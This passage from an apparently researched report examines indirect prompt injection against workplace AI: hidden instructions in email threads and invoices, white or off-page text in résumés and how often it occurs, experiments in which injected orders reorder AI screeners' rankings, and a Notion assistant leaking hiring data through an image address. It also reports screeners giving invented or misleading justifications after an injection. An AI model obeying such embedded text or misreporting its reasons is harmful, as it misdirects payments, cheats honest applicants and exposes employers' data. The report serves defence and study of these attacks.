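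An assistant may also read parts of an email thread that a person would skip. Radware points out that an attacker can hide instructions at the end of a long thread or in a disclaimer. The latest sender can also edit the quoted messages, since they are just text. Authentication checks apply to the new email as a whole, so they can't show whether a colleague really wrote a message quoted in it.

Forged attribution has already misled coding agents. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), researchers made an attacker's comment on the code-sharing site GitHub look as if the project's maintainer had written it. Three coding agents asked for approval before running the attacker's command, but they presented it as the maintainer's fix, so users would probably have approved it. The researchers suggest that emails falsely attributed to managers or colleagues could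 work the same way.

Attachments create a similar problem because an agent that records invoices usually has to read them. A valid DKIM signature shows only that an attachment arrived as the signing domain sent it, so any hidden text would also arrive intact.

The agent may not see the results of email authentication checks. According to *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, agents typically read mail through interfaces that pass on the sender, subject and body but not the raw authentication headers. The company's mail system may have used those results to reject forgeries, but the agent can't use them to judge a message that got through.

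A trusted sender can also make an attack more likely to work. *ClawSafety* (2026), a set of attack tests on AI agents, found that requests for data succeeded most often when they appeared to come from a team lead or direct manager. If agents give similar weight to emails from a long-standing supplier, a compromised supplier account would be more useful to an attacker than a new domain.

### Invoices and procurement agents

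Software companies are offering agents for this work. Microsoft has a Procurement Agent in preview. SAP describes how an agent could handle a supplier's email about a late invoice by checking whether the goods arrived, whether the invoice is eligible for payment and whether the company has already paid it. The agent would then suggest several actions to a procurement employee.

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an email steering a company's invoice or procurement agent into making a payment. The closest evidence concerns emails meant to mislead employees through an AI assistant's summary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes research published on 7 October by Barracuda, an email security company. One of Barracuda's real-world examples was an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI summarising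 it to add an urgent task changing a vendor's payment details, so that the employee would send money to the attacker. The article doesn't report that any employee did so.

Barracuda also analysed a phishing campaign that combined hidden AI instructions with a password-protected attachment, but did not say how widespread it was. The sample came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation.

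Barracuda's invoice email resembles an attack that Zenity demonstrated in 2025. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes how a planted message made Google's Gemini give the attacker's bank routing details to a user who had asked for a vendor's. Neither attack needs a way to exfiltrate data, because the employee makes the payment.

Two other reports from 2026 involve payments but not emailed invoices. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their company, Blue41, tested the Dutch bank's assistant and found that the text of a single bank transfer could make it show a customer a convincing phishing message. The Hacker News (2026) describes a hypothetical example from Microsoft in which a payload in a tool's description makes an invoice agent send an attacker 30 unpaid invoices.

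An agent can partly protect itself by checking a requested change against other records. In *ClawSafety*, researchers tried to get an agent to accept a fraudulent routing number for wire transfers. They succeeded with the fifth version of their attack, which planted the number in two sets of meeting notes, an audit trail, a file of payees and a reminder from a trusted sender. They concluded that the agent's main defence against email attacks was to check a claimed change against every source it had.

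An outsider with access only to a supplier's mailbox could send the reminder but normally couldn't edit the meeting notes or audit trail. Checking an email against the company's records is a much weaker safeguard if those records are themselves filled in from email. Microsoft's hypothetical invoice agent copies payment details from incoming messages into the CRM, so an attacker's first email could create the record that appears to confirm a second email.

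Barracuda recommends that a person approve payments and changes to vendor details. Companies often have an employee phone the supplier before changing its bank details. This works even if the attacker controls the supplier's mailbox, but IOFM warns that the call can fail if the employee uses contact details that the fraudster provided. If the employee asks an AI assistant for the supplier's phone number, the assistant might take it from the latest email, which the fraudster may have sent.

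## Hidden text in résumés and how common it is

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far, but real job applicants already hide text in their résumés. One large study found hidden text in about 1% of résumés. Most of it lists skills or experience, and instructions to an AI system are much rarer.

### How one PDF can hold two texts

Suppose the freezer manufacturer advertises for a service technician, and an applicant uploads a résumé as a PDF. The file stores instructions for which characters to draw, where, and in what font, size and colour. A viewer follows these instructions to show the recruiter the page. A text extractor, which prepares the résumé for an AI screener, collects the characters and largely ignores how they look. The applicant can therefore hide text from the recruiter, but not from the screener, by changing only how the viewer draws it.

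Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, describe four ways to do this:

- Colour: the text matches its background, usually white on white.
- Size: the letters are one point high or smaller, about a tenth of normal type.
- Position: the text lies outside the visible page or behind another object.
- Layers: the text sits in a part of the file that extractors read but viewers don't display.

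*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes several more ways to hide text, such as fully transparent letters and a doctored font that draws every character as a blank. Extraction programs also differ in which text they pick up. A common one, pdftotext, skips text in a switched-off layer or beyond the outer boundary of the page, but according to Murray, ChatGPT can read both. A company that checks résumés with one program may therefore approve a file containing text that the program missed but its AI assistant can read.

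The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that a British recruiter, Louis Taylor, found a line at the bottom of an engineering candidate's résumé telling ChatGPT to call the candidate exceptionally well qualified. The line was white, and he saw it only because he had turned all the text black. Changing the text color wouldn't have revealed text placed outside the page. Another candidate hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo.

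Hidden text in a résumé stays hidden from the recruiter only if they look at the PDF itself. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant quoted in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), says that employers' software usually makes all the text visible to recruiters.

### How Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés

Zhang and colleagues work at several American universities and at hireEZ, a recruiting software company that supplied the résumés. They used two datasets, from which hireEZ had removed names and contact details. One held 83,277 résumés that passed through hireEZ's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other held 113,405 résumés, dating from July 2019 to December 2025, from several employers' applicant tracking systems, the databases in which companies keep job applications.

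They built two detectors. The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) first applies four rules to each piece of text in the PDF, checking for type smaller than 4 points, text whose colour nearly matches its background, regions where the pixels barely vary, and regions where less than 1.5% of the pixels differ from the background.

HCD's colour rule treats each colour as a point with red, green and blue coordinates from 0 to 255, and flags text less than 15 units from its background. On a white page (255 on all three), grey text at 247 on all three is 13.9 units away, so the rule flags it. Grey text at 246 is 15.6 units away and passes this rule, although a reader would hardly see it either. One of the other rules might still catch it.

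About 2% of résumés break at least one rule. A language model, GPT-5 in this study, then classifies each suspicious excerpt as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as a leftover piece of a watermark.

The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) gives GPT-5 pictures of the pages along with the extracted text, and prompts it to identify which text is missing from the pictures and whether someone seems to have hidden it on purpose. Because VDA doesn't rely on rules, it should also work against hiding tricks nobody has thought of yet. But the model sometimes misses hidden text in long documents or flags visible text as hidden. VDA also takes about 25 seconds and costs about 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and a hundredth of a cent for HCD.

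Zhang and colleagues therefore used HCD for the full count. It flagged 2,030 résumés (1.03%), of which 993 came from the matching product (1.19% of its résumés) and 1,037 from the tracking systems (0.91% of theirs).

### Whether 1% is a lower bound

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the matching dataset and checked some of the results by hand to see how often the detectors were right. A reviewer confirmed a case if the text was in the file, a person could hardly see it, and its content looked like an attempt to influence screening.

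| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

They used these checks to estimate each detector's precision, the share of flagged résumés that contain what the detector is meant to find. HCD flagged 793 résumés. If all 517 in the first row and 60% of the 276 in the second are real, about 683 of the flags are correct, a precision of 86.1%. For VDA, the same calculation gives 558 out of 602, or 92.7%.

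Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because HCD may have missed hidden text that nobody has found. But HCD also wrongly flagged about 110 résumés and missed at least 41, and correcting for these known errors lowers the rate in this group from 1.28% to 1.17%.

The original figure is a lower bound only if at least another 70 or so of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged contain hidden text. That is about one in 900, so a sample of 100 would usually contain none of them. The sample also can't rule out a much higher rate, because if 3% of the unflagged résumés had hidden text, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 100. The true rate could therefore be somewhat below 1% or several times higher, so 1% is better read as a rough estimate than as a lower bound.

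The check also covered only part of the data. VDA timed out on many résumés, mostly unusually long ones, so Zhang and colleagues left about a quarter of the matching dataset out of the comparison. They did not check HCD's precision on the tracking-system dataset, which contains all the older files. If its precision was the same across both datasets, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés are real cases, or 0.9% of all the résumés.

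Both detectors look for hidden text, so the count would miss any instructions to the screener written in ordinary black type. It would probably also miss code inside a photo's file data, since neither detector searches there.

HCD's false alarms were mostly parts of templates and design elements, such as decorative text in the background colour. If a company rejected everyone HCD flagged, about one in seven of those people would have done nothing wrong. The Star quotes a recruiter who finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicant each time.

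Even a confirmed case doesn't prove that the applicant meant to cheat. Tianlong Chen, a co-author who was hireEZ's chief AI scientist when it collected the data, says some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University news release). Max Leaming, who leads data science at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, told Dodds that recruiters or résumé-sending services could also be adding the text. He said recruiters have a motive because they earn money from successful applications.

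### How much of the hidden text gives orders

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to sort the hidden text into two kinds. Instruction injection tells the screening model what to do, for example to disregard its task and recommend the applicant. Data injection adds content for the system to consider, such as a list of skills, without giving an instruction. Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching dataset and 95.7% in the tracking-system dataset.

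That leaves about 139 résumés with instructions (9.5% of 993 and 4.3% of 1,037), or 0.07% of all 196,682 résumés. Kingery writes that at least 1% of résumés contained "hidden instructions", which is about 14 times too high.

The instructions were fairly crude. About 60% combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then dictating a verdict. Roughly 28% were simple requests, sometimes just to be hired. In a few, applicants pretended they had already passed the screening. None contained the strings of apparently meaningless characters that researchers generate by computer to steer a particular model. An applicant would have trouble producing such a string without access to the employer's system, or at least to the same model.

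The hidden data was mostly skills, such as the names of programming tools. Other applicants hid work experience, a certification or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues call some of the hidden experience "fabricated", but they did not set out to verify the résumés' claims. An applicant may have a hidden skill and have left it off the visible page to save space.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why applicants prefer hiding data, such as extra skills, to hiding instructions. First, screening software often splits a résumé into fields, such as skills and education, before any model evaluates it. A hidden instruction may be lost at this step, while a hidden skill goes into the skills field. Second, data may be more reliable because it can raise a score under almost any design, whereas an instruction works only if a model reads and follows it. *ResumeShield*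 (2026), which proposes a defence for résumé screening, presents this greater reliability as a finding of the study, but Zhang and colleagues offered it only as a hypothesis.

The study doesn't show whether hidden text got anyone an interview, because the résumés came without hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to try attacks on live systems. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how prompt injection affects rankings in controlled experiments (see the section on AI screening).

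Differences between groups of applicants were small. In the matching dataset, HCD flagged 1.26% of people with a master's degree and 1.07% of those with only a bachelor's. It flagged 0.56% of people with a PhD, but that was only seven flagged résumés. Technology workers had the most flagged résumés because so many of them applied, and their rate was close to average. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, told Dodds that its own data showed higher rates for technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity jobs.

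Arts and design was among the job functions with the highest rates in the hireEZ data. The numbers for it are small, however, and HCD tends to mistake decorative text for manipulation, so the high rate may only reflect designers having more decorative résumés.

### The rate from 2019 to 2025

Applicants hid text in résumés well before employers commonly used language models to screen them. In the tracking-system dataset, HCD flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in every half-year from late 2019 to late 2023. Zhang and colleagues say the early cases were mainly data injection, aimed at software that searched for keywords. Fortune (2024) also reported that the white-font trick had "been around for years".

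The rate then rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. In the matching dataset, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. According to the paper's abstract, prevalence "has increased noticeably over the past one to two years", which is true of 2024 but not 2025.

Kingery reports that the monthly number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Zhang and colleagues estimated the monthly numbers by multiplying the rate of manipulation by the total number of résumés that hireEZ's matching product received. The rate fell by about a third over those months, so a sevenfold rise would mean that the total grew roughly tenfold. Recruiters using the product would have had more manipulated résumés to deal with, even though an individual applicant was no more likely to have submitted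 one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2024 peak to publicity about prompt injection, and suspect that applicants later became more cautious as employers began to catch them. They didn't test either explanation. Ready-made tools may also have contributed. In 2023 Greshake, lead author of the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, published a tool that hides text in PDFs. Murray later found documents online containing the tool's exact default text.

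Hidden instructions may have become more common even though hidden text overall did not. They appear in about 0.11% of résumés in the newer matching dataset and 0.04% of those in the tracking-system dataset. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of potential growth, but the datasets come from different sources as well as different periods, so the difference may have a cause other than growth over time.

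### Why general detectors failed on résumés

Zhang and colleagues took three general-purpose prompt injection detectors built by research groups and tried them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. One detector, PromptArmor, shares its name with the security firm that attacked Rovo.

| Detector | Recall (share of the 100 cases found) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% |
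| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% |

DataSentinel found most of the cases only because it flagged nearly every résumé. It found 87 cases with a precision of 0.9%, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 résumés. Picking résumés at random would have given a precision of 1%.

The other two did better than their recall suggests, since they look for instructions to a model. If the 100 cases resembled the rest of the matching dataset, only nine or ten contained such instructions, and the seven PromptArmor found may be most of those. The comparison also favours the researchers' own approach, because the test included only cases that both HCD and VDA had already found.

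A detector that reads only the extracted text could not reliably have found the remaining cases, because a line listing Python and SQL contains the same characters whether the applicant printed it in black or hid it in white. A detector has to examine the page itself to tell the two apart, as HCD and VDA do. Even then, it can only establish that the applicant concealed the line, so it would miss a false claim in visible text.

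### PhantomLint

Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, built PhantomLint to find hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages. The tool first searches the extracted text for phrases that resemble ten common ones, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a claim that the candidate is well qualified. When it finds a match, it makes an image of that part of the page and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from pictures. If the suspicious words are missing from the OCR output, PhantomLint reports them as hidden.

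OCR software can sometimes read text that people can't, such as off-white letters on a white page, so Murray had PhantomLint blur low-contrast areas before reading them. Before it starts, PhantomLint also switches on all hidden layers and enlarges the page so that it doesn't miss text there.

PhantomLint found the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different hiding methods. It also found all 113 real documents with hidden prompts in a collection from the web, 65 of them CVs. However, Murray assembled most of that collection by searching Google for phrases very similar to the ones PhantomLint looks for. The perfect score therefore shows that it can recognise hidden text with familiar wording, but is little evidence that it would catch instructions an applicant words in a new way.

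To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, a machine learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, a false alarm rate of 0.092%. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either their authors had removed the prompts by then or PhantomLint missed them.

The phrase search partly explains the low false alarm rate, because PhantomLint only examines the appearance of text that resembles an instruction. For the same reason, it would miss most of what Zhang and colleagues counted, since a hidden list of skills doesn't resemble an instruction. An employer mainly worried about applicants giving orders to its assistant might accept those misses in return for few false accusations. On a laptop, PhantomLint took an average of 44 seconds per document in the web collection, so it would be slow for a company with thousands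 of applications.

### Estimates from recruiting companies

Greenhouse says it processes about 300 million applications a year, and estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star. This is close to the hireEZ figure, though Greenhouse may define a trick differently.

ManpowerGroup reports a much higher figure, finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Dodds adds that the 10% applies only to résumés scanned by a new system called Sophie, and that Leaming put the overall share at probably a "single digit percentage". Without a second step like HCD's, ManpowerGroup's count of hidden text could include watermarks and template remnants, and the articles don't say whether the company has such a step.

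Surveys report far higher numbers. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 41% of 1,200 American job seekers said they used prompt injections, which the company describes as hidden text meant to bypass AI filters. The share of people should be higher than the share of résumés, because someone can do this once and then send dozens of normal applications. But to match the 1% that Greenhouse found on its own platform, these job seekers could have hidden text in only about one in 40 of their applications, assuming they applied as often as everyone else. More likely, some respondents meant something else, such as adding visible keywords or using AI to write the résumé. The measured rates are therefore better evidence of what employers receive.

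### Résumés compared with web pages

Khodayari and colleagues' search of the public web, described earlier, found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight per million. They looked only for explicit instructions, so their figure is comparable to the 0.07% of résumés that contain instructions, or about 700 per million. By this measure, instructions to AI systems are almost 90 times as common in résumés as on web pages. Using the 1% figure instead would raise the ratio to nearly 1,300, but that figure includes keyword stuffing, which the web search didn't count.

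Even the smaller ratio is approximate. The web search could match only 3,963 known phrases, while HCD can find hidden text regardless of its wording. However, the web search also counted visible instructions, which HCD ignores. A large gap is still plausible because applicants know that software may read their résumés and they want the job, whereas most people who publish web pages have no comparable reason to address an AI system.

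People hide text in résumés and web pages in similar ways. Among injections in the displayed content of web pages, the most common technique was using a text colour close to the background, followed by covering the text with another object and placing it outside the visible area. But about 70% of all the injections were in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code. A screener that processes a candidate's personal website as well as the résumé could pick up that text too.

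Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections that promoted a job candidate, on 40 pages. They also found that some employers hid instructions in application forms to expose AI agents that fill them in automatically, for example by getting the agent to include a particular phrase in its answer.

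## What inserted text does to AI screening of applicants

Zhang and colleagues counted hidden text in real résumés but did not test whether it helped the applicants. Other researchers have tested this on screeners they set up themselves. Adding one sentence moved a weak applicant from near the bottom of the list to the top with some models but had little effect with others.

### One injected résumé among ten

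Baxi and colleagues define prompt injection as subtle self-promotional text that adds no qualifications but is meant to influence the model. A hidden list of skills falls outside this definition, while a sentence that only praises the applicant counts even though it gives the model no instructions.

In one experiment, researchers wrote ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job that required five years' experience, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini each rank them from 1 to 10. They then added a sentence to one résumé that either praised the candidate or ordered the model to place the candidate above everyone else. They compared that résumé's rank before and after the change across 100 rounds, with the résumés in random order. Both models received plain text, so the experiment tested the effect of the added sentence but did not test ways of hiding it.

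When all ten candidates had the same experience, DeepSeek moved the injected résumé up by about four places, whether the inserted sentence was praise or an order. The largest possible average gain is 4.5 places, because the average starting place in a list of ten is 5.5. GPT-4o-mini moved the résumé up by 0.6 places for the praise and 2.4 for the order.

Baxi and colleagues then mixed five candidates who had ten years' experience with five who had only five years'. Suppose the freezer manufacturer's applicants for the technician job split the same way, and Erik, who has five years' experience, ranks eighth. The average gains that Baxi and colleagues found for the less experienced group would move him as follows:

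| Model | Sentence Erik adds | Average gain | Erik's average new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.0 | 8.0 |

Erik would rarely end up fifth, though. He would probably either jump to the top or hardly move, because with DeepSeek, praise moved the less experienced candidates up in only 41% of attempts. The successful attempts must therefore have raised them by at least 7.4 places on average (3.04 ÷ 0.41).

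Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates the effect of the order on DeepSeek. The five weaker candidates can't have started lower than eighth on average, the midpoint of places six to ten, so a gain of 6.5 places put their average at 1.5 or better, above nearly all the stronger candidates. The paper also concludes that injection is weaker when candidates differ in quality. This is true of the other three combinations, but DeepSeek's average gain for the order was about the same in both pools (4.2 and 4.1 places).

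The experiment tested only two models and one job, and real candidates differ in more than years of experience, so its results are a limited guide to what an employer's system would do. The experiment is better evidence that rankings can fail this badly than of how often they do.

### When several applicants do it

The advantage shrank as more candidates added the sentence. With DeepSeek, once about eight of the ten candidates had added it, few of them still moved up.

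Part of this decline is arithmetic. If *k* of ten equal candidates add the sentence and the model ranks all of them above the rest, they gain an average of (10 − *k*)/2 places. One candidate gains 4.5 places, five gain an average of 2.5, and ten gain an average of zero. With eight, two-thirds of them should still move up, but far fewer did, so the sentence also seems to lose some influence when most résumés contain it.

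Baxi and colleagues did not model the effect on candidates who add nothing. Since ranks are relative, these candidates lose whatever the others gain. By the same arithmetic, each would fall *k*/2 places, or 1.5 places if three of the ten inject. As more candidates inject, the tactic may therefore become less useful to those who use it while still hurting those who don't. At the rate of about 1% that Zhang and colleagues found, few small pools would contain two injected résumés, so most people who try it today compete only with honest applicants.

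### Orders, keywords, invented jobs and relaxed requirements

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and real job advertisements. Models rated each candidate separately as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack counted as successful if the rating rose. The paper reports nine models but lists twelve configurations, some of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning before it answers. Two of these configurations, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning, did so badly that the table shows them separately.

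| Inserted text | Success in ten configurations | Success in the two GPT-5 configurations with minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A statement, labelled as an instruction, that the candidate is a strong match | 8% to 39% | 83% to 92% |
| Keywords from the job advertisement | 7% to 23% | 82% to 94% |
| An invented job history | 17% to 46% | 97% to 100% |
| A notice that the employer has relaxed the job's requirements | 33% to 98% | 96% to 99% |

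The notice of relaxed requirements worked best in most configurations, but it also included an instruction to rate every applicant a strong match. The study therefore can't show how much of the notice's success came from the false claim and how much came from the instruction.

Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's approach to safety training made GPT-5 vulnerable, because praising a candidate is harmless in itself and gives the model no reason to refuse. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 Mini's average fell from about 95% to 21% when they set it to reason at length.

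They also tried four positions: the start and end of the profile's "About" section, data fields such as the candidate's name, and the end of the résumé. One passage of the paper names the data fields as the most vulnerable position, and another names the end of the résumé. The paper's figures slightly favour the data fields, which had the highest rate in six of the twelve configurations, against four for the end of the résumé. The average rates for the four positions ranged only from 36% to 45%, so position mattered much less than wording.

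Three people with hiring experience also rated 61 of the pairs and unanimously rejected the candidate in 19. The models accepted about 5% of these candidates without an attack and 42% with one.

### What the defences cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested two defences. The first told the model to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat. The second gave the model extra training on 10,000 ordinary chatbot tasks, each with an unrelated instruction inserted, which taught it to point out the inserted text. The researchers then ran the defended screeners on unaltered profiles.

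| Defence | Average attack success | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46.2% |
| Instruction about cheating | 32% | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 27% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16% | 26.8% |

With both defences, the screener rejected another 19.4 of every 100 honest candidates. Mu and colleagues describe this as preserving 80.6% of the system's utility, but that figure includes candidates the screener would have rejected anyway. It now rejected about 42% of the honest candidates it had previously accepted. The instruction barely helped against the notice of relaxed requirements, which still succeeded 81% of the time.

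It is harder to say whether these rejections were wrong, because three undefended models accepted 20%, 46% and 80% of the same candidates, and the human raters often disagreed too. A stricter screener might be closer to what an employer wants. But these candidates' profiles had not changed, so they went from accepted to rejected because of a precaution against other people.

### How the pipeline decides which text works

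A simple keyword matcher compares the words in a résumé with those in the advertisement. If Erik hides "refrigeration" and "compressor repair" in white text, his score rises. A hidden instruction to hire him has no effect, because the software only counts words.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that sorting a résumé into fields may discard a hidden instruction. This is more likely if ordinary code extracts the fields. If a language model extracts them, the instruction can steer that model and end up in a field that a later model reads. The security audit *Narrative Privilege Escalation* demonstrated this on an open-source recruitment agent, so extracting fields is not a reliable filter alone.

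A model that reads the whole document responds to invented facts as well as instructions. In Mu and colleagues' tests, an invented job history worked better than the plain instruction in ten of the twelve configurations, while bare keywords worked worse than the instruction in ten. This partly supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that applicants prefer hidden data because it is more reliable. But most of the hidden data Zhang and colleagues found was lists of skills, which suit a keyword matcher better than a language model.

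Whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer also matters. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. The same model still shortlisted the candidate every time when asked for a yes or no. A skill added in hidden text and worth a few points could therefore decide a ranking by score without affecting a pass-or-fail screen.

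### Reasons that change with the verdict

An injection can alter both an applicant's score and the model's reasons for it, which recruiters may read if they distrust the score. Roy and colleagues tested four newer models with instructions in résumés and improper requests from the employer's own staff. The model's justification had a new fault, such as marking an unmet requirement as met, in all 93 cases where an attempt reversed the decision, but in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held.

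Three of the four models frequently obeyed instructions in résumés when nothing marked the résumé as untrusted, with compliance reaching about 96%. Separating the candidate's text from the model's own instructions reduced compliance to below 6% in the best cases, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying.

In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) gave two versions of the model Qwen 3 30B three invented CVs for a data science job in Mannheim, including one from a supermarket cashier with a business degree. Both versions chose the best-qualified candidate until Wirth added a hidden order to the cashier's CV to select him, and then both chose the cashier. The standard version's justification cited Python work that his CV didn't mention. The justification from the version that reasons before answering was that, as a native German speaker, he would fit in best.

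A recruiter could catch the Python claim by opening the CV, but the argument about fit contains no false fact. Wirth did not measure how often either would happen. In another test with more convoluted orders, the reasoning version revealed what it had done by writing that it had "reframed" a weakness as a strength.

### From a better score to the employer's data

An applicant who gets a better score with inserted text cheats the other applicants and may cause the employer to miss a good hire, but no data leaves the company. This attack can work on a screener that only produces scores, while stealing data or acting in the employer's name requires an assistant that can do more.

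Suppose Priya, a recruiter at the freezer manufacturer, has an assistant that can open every applicant's file, search her mailbox and manage her calendar. A résumé could contain injected instructions to collect the other applicants' salary expectations and interview notes and include them in the reply to the sender. It could also contain instructions to send rejections to the strongest candidates or cancel their interviews, which would need no exfiltration route. As with Dana's assistant, every permission check would pass because Priya is allowed to do these things.

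The sender of an application containing inserted text could be trying to steal data rather than get the job. Unlike a real applicant, who loses a chance of employment if caught, a data thief using a false name loses nothing and can apply again. Kutal (2025) demonstrates résumé injection against an AI recruiter and warns that attackers could mass-produce such documents.

PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack the security firm staged on the assistant in Notion, an application for shared documents. A user uploaded a résumé containing hidden text and asked the assistant to update the candidate's notes in a hiring tracker. The assistant instead inserted an image into the page, with the tracker's contents in the image's web address. When the user's browser requested the image, it sent the attacker salary expectations, feedback on candidates and the company's diversity hiring goals.

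Notion asked the user to approve the outside address, but it had already saved the edit, so the data was sent regardless of the user's answer. Notion also scanned uploaded files for malicious text, and PromptArmor did not focus on getting past that scan. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports, and HackerOne closed the report as not applicable. Notion fixed the flaw on 7 January 2026, the day PromptArmor published it.

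*Narrative Privilege Escalation* reports an audit that likewise got a recruitment agent to email out an internal job offer containing discriminatory criteria that applicants were never meant to see. Both attacks leaked material the system already had for the task. There appears to be no published demonstration of a résumé making an assistant search a recruiter's mailbox or change a calendar, although the email attacks described earlier make this plausible.

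### Applicants who say it worked

Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) describes a Reddit post by an applicant who, after months without success, used tiny white text to hide an instruction to recommend him. He wrote that he had an interview within 24 hours and two more scheduled that week. The blog says "Who knows" about whether the hidden text led to the interviews.

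That verdict is right, because the post doesn't establish that any of these employers used a language model, or that he would have received no replies without the text. People who try the trick and get no reply also have less reason to post about it. A fair test would require sending matched applications with and without the text to many employers, which would waste recruiters' time and could take places from real applicants.

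Recruiters also have reasons to doubt that hidden prompts work. In a Business Insider report relayed by the HR news site People Matters, Nathalia Aryani, an HR director at a property management company, says recruiters often review applications in batches and stop when they have enough suitable people. A hidden prompt would be useless if the batches follow the order of arrival. But if software sorts the applications first, stopping early makes a high rank more valuable.

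### Employers' responses and false accusations

Lawyers writing for employers in 2026 mostly recommend keeping people in charge of the decision. *AI Prompt Injections*, an article by the American law firm Mintz, calls meaningful human review "the single most important safeguard". It also advises employers to ask vendors how they detect hidden text, give AI tools only the access they need, and require confirmation before sensitive actions. Ohio Employer Law Blog adds that an employer who finds an injection should stop the affected process, preserve the logs and work out what the AI disclosed or changed.

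Human review protects less than it seems to if reviewers see only the shortlist. They may notice that Erik is unqualified, but they won't see the candidate he displaced unless they also check some of the rejected applications.

Employers who find hidden text are also tempted to treat the applicant as a fraud. According to People Matters, Paul Lee, chief executive of the captioning company InnoCaption, found that an application for a legal and compliance job contained about 1,500 characters of white text instructing AI systems to rate the applicant highly. It is hard to imagine an innocent explanation for that text, but a hidden list of skills may have come with a template. Yet both the earlier article and a follow-up by Mintz (2026) describe hidden skills as fabricated, which the hireEZ study did not establish.

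An honest applicant who is falsely accused could lose the job and may never learn why. Neither Mintz's first article nor Ohio Employer Law Blog advises employers to ask for an explanation before rejecting someone. An employer could instead ignore the hidden text and assess the visible résumé, which would remove the advantage without requiring the employer to decide who put the text there. Mu and colleagues told the screener to reject cheats, which left that accusation to the model, and their honest candidates fared worse as a result.

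## Why a shared index loses track of which text came from outside

A recruiter who opens a résumé knows that an applicant wrote it. But companies also copy tickets, emails and form entries into shared indexes. When an assistant retrieves a passage from such an index months later, the employee using the assistant may not know that someone outside the company wrote the passage. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives a support ticket as an example of a legitimate channel through which an attacker can plant instructions in a knowledge base. It adds that one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

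Dana's assistant read the freezer ticket because she asked about it. Once the ticket is in a shared index, an assistant can also retrieve it when someone in accounts asks about refunds.

### From the ticket portal into the index

Suppose the freezer manufacturer keeps its tickets in Jira and its employees use Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft supplies a connector, a program that regularly copies Jira records into the index that Copilot searches. The ticket would go through six steps, most of them common to any such index:

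1. Connector. By default, Microsoft's connector copies every issue in every project and checks for changes every 15 minutes. Customers' tickets therefore enter the same index as the developers' own tasks. Jira itself still shows who filed each one.
2. Text extraction. Software turns the record into plain text. The words survive, but an indent or a colour that marked a quotation may not.
3. Splitting. Indexing software usually cuts long texts into passages, because the models used in the next step accept only a limited length. If the ticket opens with a line saying that a customer wrote it, only the first passage keeps that line.
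4. Embedding. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The model receives only the words, so a sentence gets the same numbers whether a customer or the head of security wrote it.
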